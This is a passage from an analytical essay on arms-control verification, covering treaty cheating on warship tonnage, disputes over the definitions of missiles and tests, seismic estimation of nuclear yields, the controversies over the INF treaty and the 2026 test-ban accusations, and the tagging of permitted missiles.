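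| Ship or class | Declared standard displacement (tons) | True standard displacement (tons) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gorizia*, Italian cruiser | 10,000 | 11,683 | 17% |
| *Bismarck*, German battleship | 35,000 | 41,700 | 19% |
| *Mogami* class, Japanese cruisers | 8,500 | about 11,200 | 32% |

The figure of 11,683 tons for the *Gorizia* comes from Military Wiki's *Italian cruiser Gorizia*. Destinations Journey's *Gorizia on May 5, 1938* recounts that the ship put into Gibraltar for repairs in August 1936 after an explosion in a fuel tank. Knowledge (XXG), a mirror of Wikipedia, adds that British officials examined the ship, concluded that it was over 10,000 tons and made no formal complaint. These are weak sources, but if they are right, Britain knew that a treaty partner was cheating and let it pass. Schelling's hundred-and-first gas shell is a close parallel. The extra tonnage made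 the cruiser somewhat better, and a protest might have put the whole treaty at risk.

Navies also exploited the categories. The 1922 treaty set no total for warships below 10,000 tons, which Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) calls its most notable gap, and the powers began building cruisers right up to that limit. In 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to cap their cruiser totals as well. The treaty text at the National Library of New Zealand defines a cruiser as any surface warship, other than a battleship or carrier, above 1,850 tons or with a gun above 5.1 inches. It gave separate allowances to cruisers with guns above and below 6.1 inches. Japan armed the *Mogami* class with 6.1-inch guns and counted the ships in the lighter group, then replaced the guns with 8-inch ones after the treaties had lapsed. Foreign observers could see a cruiser's current guns more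 easily than they could tell which guns its hull could take later.

The London treaty of 1936 kept the 35,000-ton limit. It lowered the maximum gun to 14 inches, but the limit would return to 16 inches if any of the Washington powers refused the change. It also required its parties to tell each other in advance about the ships they meant to build. The British magazine Shipping Wonders of the World thought this exchange one of the conference's outstanding achievements. The exchange could dispel rumours about ships that nobody was building, but it was little use against a government prepared to send false figures, as Germany did in July 1936.

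### The search for the aggressive weapon

The World Disarmament Conference, where delegates argued over 25-ton and 70-ton tanks, opened in Geneva in February 1932. It tried to select weapons for restriction by their military function. Supporters argued that if every state gave up the weapons most useful for attack, defenders would gain the advantage and states would fear each other less. But each delegation tended to judge its rivals' weapons aggressive and not its own.

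Britain and the United States defended the battleship and wanted to abolish the submarine. France, which relied on submarines because it could not match the British fleet, considered them defensive. Japan wanted to abolish aircraft carriers, which could bring American bombers across the Pacific. The German delegation proposed classing weapons as aggressive if the Treaty of Versailles had denied them to Germany, on the grounds that the victors must have thought them dangerous when they wrote it.

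These positions were self-interested, but negotiating in good faith would not have solved the problem. A tank can lead an invasion or drive out an invader, and heavy guns can destroy a neighbour's fortresses or defend one's own. Whether a weapon is aggressive depends on how its army plans to use it, which a foreign inspector cannot determine by examining the weapon.

The Treaty of Versailles had a better rule, which banned Germany from making or importing "armoured cars, tanks and all similar constructions suitable for use in war", at any weight and for any purpose. Germany secretly tested tanks in the Soviet Union, but because the ban was total, it had to hide every one. In June 1932 President Hoover proposed a similar ban for all countries, covering all tanks, bombers and large mobile guns. Several powers would not give up so much, and the British draft convention of March 1933 went back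 to a weight limit of 16 tons per tank. Germany left the conference that October, and the talks petered out in 1934.

States still consider attack and defence when they choose what to limit. In *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, a thesis comparing more than 30 agreements over a century, Lippert (2025) notes that a government may leave missile defences out of the talks because it regards them as defensive. Yet he defines such agreements as requiring measurable restrictions on quantity or geography. In the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, negotiators limited tanks because they feared a surprise offensive. But they defined a tank by its weight, gun and turret, so an inspector did not need to know how anyone planned to use it.

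### When is a missile heavy?

SALT I froze the number of missile launchers and prohibited converting a launcher for a "light" missile into one for a "heavy" missile. American officials feared that much larger missiles, each with several warheads, would make the freeze worthless. The agreement did not define "light" or "heavy." *Vladivostok and Beyond* (Firmage and Henry, 1975) reports that the Americans pressed for a definition for several months. The Soviet negotiators replied that the freeze was only temporary and that both sides could easily tell the two apart.

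In 1972, both governments appear to have regarded the Soviet SS-11 and the American Minuteman as light missiles, and the SS-9 and the Titan as heavy. But these examples could not settle how to classify a new missile of intermediate size. The United States therefore issued a unilateral statement defining a heavy missile as one significantly larger in volume than the largest light missile then in service. It told Moscow that it would draw the line at 70 cubic metres, just above the SS-11's 69.

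The two sides agreed not to increase the dimensions of their silos by more than 10 to 15% when modernising them, but the text did not specify which dimensions. If a silo grew by 15% in depth alone, its volume would also grow by 15%. If its diameter grew by 15% as well, its volume would be 1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15, or about 1.52, times the original.

In 1975 the Soviet Union began to replace some of its SS-11s with the SS-19, which was about 50% larger. That would make its volume a little over 100 cubic metres, far above the American line of 70 but close to the most that the silo rule could be read to allow. A missile does not fill its silo exactly, so the match may be a coincidence. The SS-19 could lift about 7,500 pounds, three times as much as the SS-11. Members of Congress accused Moscow of breaking the agreement, but Moscow had never accepted the American line.

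American intelligence had estimated both the size and the lifting power of the new missile, but Washington had no agreed text to compare these estimates with. Firmage and Henry report that the affair raised serious doubts about the use of unilateral statements. In the negotiators' defense, there might have been no agreement without the vague wording, but it postponed the quarrel only until the next generation of missiles.

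### Choosing what to define

The SALT I negotiators did better with missile defences, which the ABM Treaty restricted. A defence system needs interceptors, launchers and radars. Interceptors and launchers are fairly small, and a state might build them in secret and deploy them quickly. The large radars of the time were harder to hide and took longer to build. One in North Dakota stood in a building about 200 feet square and 130 feet high. The negotiators therefore made radars the main point of control, as Firmage and Henry explain. Future early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, and a satellite can photograph both their location and their direction.

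The Soviet Union later built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. American satellites found it in 1983, and its location was not in doubt. Moscow replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, a purpose the two sides had exempted, and did not admit the violation until 1989. If the rule on location had applied to every large radar, whatever its purpose, Moscow could not have used that excuse.

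When negotiators want to limit something that can't be seen, they can count something visible instead. Satellites can't show how many warheads are inside a missile's nose. In the 1974 Vladivostok outline for the next SALT treaty, Washington and Moscow agreed that if either tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type would count as having them. Flight tests are hard to hide, so each side could apply the rule without knowing what each missile carried.

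Counting rules like New START's rule for bombers are inaccurate by design. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, whatever it carried. In a 2021 paper for CSBA, a Washington think tank, the former Pentagon official Eric Edelman complains that this let the United States and Russia hold more warheads than the official ceiling. His arithmetic is right, but a count of the bombs assigned to each aircraft, though more accurate, would have been much easier to dispute.

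References to purpose cause the most trouble, from the "sole object" of a shell to the aggressiveness of a tank. Some treaties still need them, because many toxic chemicals also have peaceful uses. The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol* recounts how the protocol's negotiators met this problem when they tried to control the chemicals themselves. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with it by treating toxic chemicals as weapons unless a state holds them for permitted purposes, in types and quantities that fit those purposes. This covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet, which a fixed list could not. But a satellite photograph of a chemical plant proves very little, so the parties need records and inspectors. A missile's range, which the INF Treaty limited, and "human control" over autonomous weapons are also hard to judge from outside.

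A limit can fail even when breaches are easy to see, if it permits something almost as useful as what it forbids. In 1915 the cylinders were better than gas shells, because they worked and the early shells had not. The 1922 treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so smaller carriers did not count towards the national totals, and the powers had to extend the rules to them in 1930. The Geneva Protocol left much less room for substitutes. An army that gives up poison gas can use high explosive, which it already has, or try to argue that tear gas is allowed, but neither is a good substitute for mustard gas.

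### What a badly worded ban can still do

The gas declaration was badly drafted and did not prevent gas warfare, but it may still have helped to make gas disreputable. Germany claimed that its attack at Ypres was a reprisal for French gas, and when the Red Cross appealed against gas in February 1918, the Allies also described their own use as a reprisal. Vec points out that a plea of reprisal concedes the rule, since a state does not need to excuse a lawful act. The press was embarrassed too. Austro-Hungarian newspapers celebrated the victory on the Isonzo in October 1917 without mentioning the gas that had made it possible.

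The evidence from the war years is thin, however. Vec found few official protests after Ypres, and the Red Cross appeal came almost three years later. Governments protested far more loudly about the invasion of Belgium. They may have said little about gas because they found it distasteful, but they also wanted to use it themselves. If the declaration did stigmatise gas, the effect was clearer after 1918, when lawyers who still disagreed about Ypres could agree that nobody should use gas again. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *The legacy of chemical weapons, a century on from the ban* notes that states have used chemical weapons since 1925, but never in combat on the scale of the First World War.

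A stigma against a weapon can also survive a breach better than a bargain can. Lippert distinguishes agreements between rivals, which work like contracts, from treaties that try to set a standard for everyone. If one party to a contract cheats, the other may reasonably withdraw. A state gains much less by leaving the Chemical Weapons Convention after someone else has used gas. Unclear borderline cases therefore matter less for a treaty that sets a standard, as long as there are only a few.

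Stigma is difficult to separate from fear of retaliation. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to study a gas attack on Germany "in cold blood". He dismissed moral objections as absurd and compared changing views of gas to changing skirt lengths in women's fashion. Schmidt (2017), in *Preparing for Poison Warfare*, shows that the chiefs advised against an attack on practical grounds, chiefly that Germany would retaliate against London and that the British public might resent an ordeal the government could have avoided. Schmidt thinks they may also have exaggerated how ready Britain was, to satisfy Churchill while arguing against an attack. If so, they did not give him all their reasons for keeping gas out of the war. Churchill had already complained of "psalm-singing uniformed defeatists", which suggests that at least some officers objected on principle.

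## Nuclear testing limited by place, by size and altogether

Between 1963 and 1996 governments agreed on three limits on nuclear testing. The first banned tests everywhere except underground. The second capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The third bans every nuclear explosion, however small. Because all three restrict the same activity, they allow a fairer comparison of qualitative and quantitative limits than the limits on gas and battleships do.

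### Everywhere except underground

Fallout first prompted interest in a test ban. In early 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll yielded 15 megatons, more than twice what its designers expected, and 23 men on a Japanese fishing boat developed radiation sickness. The first proposal for a ban followed soon after, according to *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress.

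American, Soviet and British negotiators opened formal talks in October 1958. Underground tests were the main difficulty, because scientists could not always distinguish them from earthquakes with the seismometers of the time. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, while the Soviet Union wanted to agree on a ban before discussing inspection. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* quotes the Soviet ambassador Tsarapkin, who compared the talks to a quarrel over mothballs for a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods.

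By early 1963 the dispute was mainly about how many inspections to allow each year, although the two sides still disagreed about procedures and treaty language. Khrushchev offered three and Washington asked for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article on verifying limits on the computing power used to train AI, points out that both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from a seismologist.

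Neither three nor seven inspections a year was an obvious place to stop, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 50 unexplained tremors occurred in the Soviet Union each year and that one of them was a secret test. Inspectors who chose sites at random would find the test 6% of the time with three visits and 14% of the time with seven. Real inspectors would have chosen better, and even a small chance of discovery might have deterred Moscow.

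The treaty that the three governments signed in August 1963 bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors. Nobody can mistake a nuclear explosion in the open air for an earthquake, and its fallout drifts across borders, where other countries can collect it.

One of the treaty's limits was less clear than the others. The treaty also prohibits underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders. Underground tests sometimes leak, and the United States and the Soviet Union each accused the other of breaking this rule. The Office of Technology Assessment considered such leaks technical violations if the treaty is an arms control measure, since they bring no military advantage, but real violations if it is an environmental one. Neither side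 treated the leaks as a reason to resume testing in the air.

The treaty did not reduce the number of tests, because the parties moved them underground and kept using them to develop new warheads. France and China, which had not joined, continued to test in the atmosphere for years.

### A cap of 150 kilotons

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. Both wanted an agreement to show for their Moscow summit and could not finish a larger one on missiles in time. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how the two sides arrived at the treaty's limit on explosive yield. The director of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Overnight Kissinger learned that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger would accept nothing below 150, and raised the American proposal before the Soviets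 had replied. A member of the Soviet delegation recalled in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that he had expected a figure of 100, 200 or 300.

American experts thought that seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could monitor any of the three American figures, so verification did not determine the choice. 150 kilotons was most likely chosen because it interfered least with the American weapons programme. The limit also removed a possible Soviet advantage. Large explosions in Nevada had damaged buildings in Las Vegas, whereas the Soviet Union had an isolated Arctic site where it was thought to have tested weapons of up to three megatons.

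The cap did not take effect until the end of March 1976. In the meantime, the United States tested prototypes of its next generation of warheads, with yields two to seven times the coming limit, and assumed the Soviet Union was doing the same.

Weapons designers cannot predict the yield of a new device exactly, so a laboratory that aimed at 150 kilotons could exceed the limit by accident. The two governments therefore agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, although either side could ask for consultations. Officials called this the "whoops" clause. Schelling thought that a good limit made the first breach a dramatic event, whereas this clause excused the first slight, unintended breach each year, and perhaps the second, in advance.

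### From a tremor to a yield

*Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, a conference paper from the years of the dispute, divides monitoring into detecting an event, identifying it as an explosion and estimating its yield. At 150 kilotons the first two are easy, but estimating the yield was, in the paper's words, "remarkably contentious".

Seismologists usually start from the P wave, the first wave to arrive at a distant station. They measure its largest swing on the recording, *A*, and the time that one cycle takes, *T*. The magnitude is then

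*m* = log(*A*/*T*) + *C*,

where *C* corrects for the distance between the station and the explosion. They average the magnitudes from many stations and convert the result into a yield, *Y*, in kilotons, with a formula based on explosions of known size:

*m* = *a* + *b* log *Y*.

The United States kept its values of *a* and *b* secret, but the formula still shows why yields were hard to estimate precisely. If *b* is 0.75, for example, an error of 0.1 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by a factor of 10^(0.1/0.75), or about 1.36. A 150-kiloton test could then be estimated at 204 kilotons.

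The constants also depend on where the explosion happens. American seismologists had derived theirs from tests in Nevada and from French tests in the Sahara. The upper mantle under Nevada is unusually hot, and hot rock absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The rock under the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, is cooler, so an identical explosion there produces a stronger signal at distant stations. In the formula, *a* is therefore higher for Kazakhstan than for Nevada. Seismologists called the difference the bias, and most estimates of it were 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units.

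With a bias of 0.35 and *b* at 0.75, the Nevada formula would overestimate the yield of every Soviet test in Kazakhstan by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9. It would put a 150-kiloton test at about 440 kilotons.

The Nevada formula had already overestimated the yield of an American bomb. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device, called Longshot, on an Alaskan island where the rock is also less absorbent. The formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

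### The charges against Moscow

As soon as the cap took effect, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested in private, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction for bias, but it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. On the figures above, a 150-kiloton test would still be estimated at nearly 260 kilotons after that correction.

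The government increased the correction several times over the following years. Even so, from 1981 until 1990 it repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

Conservative critics objected to the correction itself. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had introduced it in 1977 to avoid challenging Moscow, and that the new calculation had made tests of around 300 kilotons legal. The timing understandably aroused suspicion, but Longshot had shown the effect in 1965, and measurements of heat flow and electrical conductivity in the western United States gave independent evidence of hot rock below. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, concluded that a failure to allow for geology had produced false claims of Soviet cheating.

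The pattern of results also suggests that the Soviet Union was observing the cap. With a correction below 0.35, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had estimated yields above 150 kilotons, but the Office of Technology Assessment found that the same method put about as many American tests over the limit. With the correction at 0.35, the six largest Soviet tests in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986 averaged about 150 kilotons, as one would expect if the country tested up to the limit but not beyond it.

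Gregory van der Vink directed the congressional study, so the study and his later article with Christopher Paine are not independent of each other. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, a campaigning group that had set up its own seismic stations around the Soviet test site. The American officials who made the charges also had an interest, since the Reagan administration opposed further limits on testing.

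### When to make an accusation

Even a perfect correction for bias would have left some random error. In 1974 American officials said their yield estimates were accurate to within a factor of two at 90% confidence, equivalent to a factor of about 2.5 at 95%. By the late 1980s they claimed a factor of two at 95%. At that accuracy, if the Soviet Union exploded 100 devices of exactly 150 kilotons, about 95 of the estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, with two or three above that range and two or three below it.

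A government that relies on such estimates has to decide how high one must be before it accuses the other side. Let *L* be the estimate above which it makes an accusation. The errors roughly follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of ln 2/1.96, or 0.354. The chance that a test of true yield *Y* leads to an accusation is therefore

1 − Φ(ln(*L*/*Y*)/0.354),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. If the government accuses only above 300 kilotons, an honest test at 150 has a 2.5% chance of triggering a false alarm. But a test at 200 kilotons, a third over the limit, has only about a one in eight chance of being caught.

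| True yield | Accuse above 150 kt (accurate to a factor of 2) | Accuse above 300 kt (factor of 2) | Accuse above 195 kt (factor of 1.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 kt (legal) | 50% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 200 kt | 79% | 13% | 58% |
| 250 kt | 93% | 30% | 97% |
| 300 kt | 97.5% | 50% | 99.9% |

Lowering the cutoff for identifying violations to 150 kilotons detects most of them, but it also wrongly flags half of all legal tests at the limit. Only better measurement can reduce both kinds of error, as the last column shows.

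The risk of a false alarm also grows with the number of tests. If a country carries out 20 tests at the 150-kiloton limit, there is a 40% chance that at least one will be measured at above 300 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated a 92% chance that at least one would be measured at 225 kilotons or more. A government that treats each high reading as a separate violation will eventually accuse a rival that has complied, so the study recommended looking at the whole pattern of tests.

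The Defense Department explained the uncertainty differently, telling two Senate committees in 1987 that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. This was misleading because a 300-kiloton test had only about a one in 40 chance of registering as 150 or less. The congressional study added that the chance of three such tests all registering that low was only about one in 64,000.

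That last figure assumes that the errors are independent, but the study attributed most of the uncertainty to the bias correction, which was the same for every test in an area. If Washington had chosen too large a correction and Moscow had known it, Moscow could have exceeded the limit every time. The remedy was to calibrate the site by exploding a device of known yield there and recording the signal at distant stations.

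### The joint experiment of 1988

The 1974 treaty had provided for an exchange of such data, but only after ratification. The US Senate did not ratify it, partly because some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough, and this delayed the data exchange that could have resolved their doubts.

The Reagan administration asked for a different method, called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it expands, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The administration expected CORRTEX to measure yields to within a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment thought seismology could be as accurate at a calibrated site. The cable must also be placed carefully, since an error of one metre in its distance from the bomb can change the result by about 50 kilotons.

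In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. Newspapers reported CORRTEX readings of 155 to 163 kilotons for the Nevada test, which was over the limit, but the State Department said the explosion had complied. TASS, the Soviet news agency, reported that Soviet seismometers far from the site had measured 140 kilotons, which was within the limit. All of these readings are compatible with a yield of 140 kilotons, but by the standard the United States had applied to the Soviet Union, it had probably committed a violation.

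In February 1990 the Bush administration's annual report dropped the phrase "likely violation" and said only that "past evidence suggested" that some Soviet tests had exceeded the cap. The treaty entered into force that December, more than sixteen years after it was signed, with a new protocol on measuring yields. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiments for the ratification. Van der Vink and Paine think most of the delay had more to do with the American argument over whether to restrict testing at all. Even so, under a complete ban the opponents could not have argued about yields.

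### How much is zero?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 removes the third step in monitoring, estimating the yield, because any nuclear explosion is a violation. The first two steps, detecting an event and identifying it as a nuclear explosion, become harder as explosions get smaller, because small tests are easier to conceal and small earthquakes and mine blasts are far more common than large ones.

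The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations. Its head, Robert Floyd, said the smallest nuclear explosion that the network can reliably identify is about 500 tonnes of TNT (CTBTO, 2026), one three-hundredth of the 1974 cap. A state can hide a somewhat larger explosion by decoupling, or setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the rock. Daley notes that decoupling was a real technique, but its usefulness to a cheat depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction.

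Governments also disagree about what counts as an explosion, which the treaty does not define. In a subcritical experiment, scientists compress plutonium with ordinary explosive, but they use too little plutonium or compress it too weakly to sustain a chain reaction. A hydronuclear test sustains a chain reaction for a moment, though it may release less energy than the ordinary explosive. The United States interprets the treaty as a "zero-yield" ban, which allows subcritical experiments but prohibits hydronuclear tests. According to the commentary *#WTH A new nuclear arms race?*, the nuclear powers have never agreed on this, and Russia and China use a more permissive definition.

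A seismometer hundreds of kilometres away cannot distinguish the two. So although the rule sounds qualitative, applying it at the lowest yields requires measuring neutrons, which only someone at the site could do.

Spring (1999), in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, urged the US Senate to reject the treaty, arguing, among other things, that very small tests were too difficult to detect. He cited a suspected Russian test in September 1999 about which American intelligence agencies could not reach a firm conclusion. He also feared that if the monitoring network detected nothing, people would take that as proof that nobody was cheating.

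The Senate did reject the treaty that October. By May 2026, 187 states had signed it, but eight states that must ratify it before it can enter into force, including the United States and China, had not done so, and Russia had withdrawn its ratification in 2023. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a statement by supporters of the ban, notes that the treaty allows short-notice inspections of suspicious sites only once it is in force.

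### Accusations against Russia and China

In 2021 the US State Department concluded that Russia, and possibly China, had carried out very small tests that broke the zero-yield standard, according to *The Foreign Service Journal* (2026). Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026) describes a long history of the three powers accusing one another of such violations.

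Washington was much more specific in February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and used decoupling to hide it. StratPost's *U.S. Says China Tested Nuke Week After Galwan Clash* quotes him as saying China had also prepared for tests with yields "in the hundreds of tons". Many explosions of that size would fall below the network's 500-tonne floor even without decoupling. China called the charge "groundless", according to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026).

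The public evidence is thin. A monitoring station in Kazakhstan recorded two tiny tremors that day, twelve seconds apart. Floyd said that both were far below the 500-tonne level. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports him as saying that nobody could confidently determine their cause from these data alone. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), a briefing from a Polish research institute, noted that the American account matched earlier speculation by outside experts but that no other government had confirmed it. The United States may have secret intelligence that would settle the matter, but other countries cannot judge it.

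The argument therefore resembles the one over 150 kilotons. An ambiguous signal can be read as a violation or as something innocent, and each government's reading depends partly on what it already believes about its rival. In 2026, however, governments disagree about whether a bomb exploded at all, whereas in the 1980s they disagreed only about the size of Soviet explosions.

### Testing "on an equal basis"

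In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had instructed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes. His meaning was unclear. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads, and that some people thought he meant missile tests. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright ruled out nuclear explosions and spoke of "noncritical" explosions instead.

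By February the policy sounded different. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, indicated that the United States was ready to carry out low-yield tests to match those it attributed to Russia and China, according to AFP's *US ready to carry out low-yield nuclear tests* (2026). Such tests would be a reprisal for a breach that the accused deny and that most of the world cannot see. "Equal" is also a hard standard to apply when each side relies on disputed intelligence to estimate the other's yields, because if the United States matches what it believes China has done, China may see only an American violation.

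The military case for such tests is weaker for the United States than for its rivals. The Hoover Institution counts 1,030 past American tests, 715 Russian and 45 Chinese, and quotes a National Research Council finding that hydronuclear tests would be "of limited value" for maintaining the American stockpile. China could learn more from them. Experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) expected other states to follow if Washington resumed full-scale tests, and to use the opportunity to catch up. *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026) makes the opposing argument, relying heavily on the claim that Russia and China are already testing.

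Washington has also tried to improve its monitoring. On 30 September 2026 it set off chemical explosives underground to learn how to detect small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the blast imitated a decoupled explosion. A few days later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the administration was pressing Beijing to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. Kimball (2025), director of the Arms Control Association, had proposed that the five main nuclear powers hold technical talks about activities at the old test sites. Instruments next to a test chamber could help provide evidence that distant seismometers cannot.

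### What made a breach overt

The 1963 treaty, which banned tests by place, came closest to what Schelling had in mind. If a party tested in the atmosphere, other countries would know, and nobody would need a formula to decide whether it was a violation. But violations were this easy to identify because the treaty left out underground tests, which were hard to detect. Between 1976 and 1990 alone, the United States and the Soviet Union carried out about 500 of them.

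The 150-kiloton cap banned some of the tests that the first treaty had allowed, but only a very large breach would have been obvious. It also restricted little that either side still wanted to do. Missiles were becoming more accurate, which reduced the need for very large warheads, and designers were getting better at using smaller tests to predict the yields of large weapons.

The complete ban prohibits more than the other limits, and a breach above about 500 tonnes would usually be noticed. A state that cheats below that level can hope to escape notice, so the accusations of 2026 concern the part of the ban that is hardest to check. Spring mentions that earlier American administrations had tried to negotiate a ban that permitted very small explosions. One argument for such a rule is that it would forbid only what the network could detect. It would also leave laboratories free to test just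 below the threshold, and each side would again have to estimate yields. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that such estimates may be inherently less accurate below ten kilotons, because small variations in the surrounding rock matter more.

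## Turning a numerical ceiling into a ban

Analysts can judge each nuclear test by itself, but to check a ceiling on missiles they have to count every missile. Negotiators can avoid the count by banning the missiles altogether. They can also require a mark on each permitted missile, so that any unmarked one is a violation.

### The missiles of 1987

At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev provisionally agreed that each country could keep 100 warheads on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet ones in Asia and the American ones in the United States. The main Soviet missile, the SS-20, carried three warheads, so the Soviet Union could have kept 33 SS-20s. Gorbachev gave up this allowance the following July, and the INF Treaty of December 1987 abolished both countries' intermediate-range missiles everywhere.

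Suppose the allowance had survived and an American satellite had photographed an SS-20 on a forest road in Siberia. SS-20s travelled on trucks, so analysts could not have told whether this was one of the 33 allowed or a thirty-fourth. Under a complete ban, the photograph alone would prove a violation. The American analysts Fetter and Garwin also pointed out, in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements* (1989), that an army with no legal missiles has no reason to train crews, test missiles or repair them. Under a numerical limit, any of these activities could hide illegal missiles or prepare for breakout.

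By June 1991, under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, while inspectors from the other side watched. Each side could remove and keep the nuclear warheads and guidance equipment before destroying the missiles. The treaty also banned production and flight tests. The ban included missiles with conventional warheads, so nobody had to establish what a missile was carrying.

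The assembly plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals, was harder to monitor. It had built the SS-20 and was still building the SS-25, a longer-ranged missile that the INF Treaty allowed. The first stages of the two looked alike, so even a complete ban on the SS-20 took a great deal of checking. American inspectors lived beside the plant for years, where they measured vehicles leaving the gate, X-rayed missile canisters and could have a few opened each year.

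### Five hundred kilometres

A limit of zero is qualitative, but the INF Treaty applied it only to missiles within a band of ranges that began at 500 kilometres. This caused little trouble for existing missiles, because the treaty listed them by name. Soviet officers maintained that their SS-23 could fly only 400 kilometres, but once Gorbachev agreed to put it on the list, its range no longer mattered. New missiles had to be judged by how far they could fly.

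The treaty defined a ballistic missile's range as the greatest distance it had flown in a test. It defined the range of a cruise missile, which flies like a small aircraft, as the distance the missile could cover before running out of fuel. A cruise missile can stop short of that distance, so a test flight of 480 kilometres does not rule out a range of 2,000.

In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. According to American intelligence, Russia first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles intended for ships or aircraft. Russia then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Either kind of test might have been legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

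Russia replied that the 9M729 could fly no further than 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it invited foreign military attachés to see a launcher and a missile canister. The Americans stayed away, arguing correctly that a display on the ground could not show how far the missile would fly. Even a demonstration flight would have proved little, because the Russians could have partly filled the tank. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001 and had never been designed to measure a cruise missile's fuel.

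NATO governments backed the American finding, but the United States never published its flight data, so outsiders could not check either side's figures. Russia's main complaint was about the American missile defence site in Romania, whose launchers were similar to those that fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships. American officials said the Romanian launchers lacked the equipment to fire Tomahawks. The United States weakened its case in August 2019, about two weeks after the treaty ended, by firing a Tomahawk from a land-based launcher of the same family.

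A ban on all ground-launched cruise missiles would have prevented disputes over range, but Russia would also have had to give up the shorter-range ones it was openly deploying. Washington decided that the range limit was restraining only the United States. DiNanno (2026), in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, told the Conference on Disarmament that the first Trump administration had left the treaty because Russian violations put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". He added that American missiles of the formerly banned ranges were close to deployment.

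### As many tags as weapons

States often want to keep some weapons of a given type. In the 1980s both superpowers were moving to missiles that could travel by road or rail, which are harder to destroy in a surprise attack but also harder to count. Fetter and Garwin proposed tagging each permitted missile to keep much of the verification advantage of a total ban. If a treaty allows 500 missiles, the parties make 500 tags, and inspectors enforce the rule "no untagged missiles".

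Without tags, inspectors learn little from a visit. They might find 30 missiles at one site in January, 40 at a second in June and 50 at a third in December. The country may have 120 missiles, or fewer if it moved some between visits. With tags, inspectors don't need to know the total, because a single missile without a valid tag is evidence of a violation wherever they find it.

The system needs the right number of tags, a secure link between each tag and its weapon, and an agreed way to check that a tag is genuine. A tag on a tank's mudguard would not be securely linked, because a crew could unbolt the mudguard and attach it to one tank after another as each was moved to a secret warehouse. Fetter and Garwin recommended tagging the turret, which is hard to remove and makes up much of the tank's value. For missiles, they suggested tagging the canister and sealing it to stop anyone changing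 what was inside.

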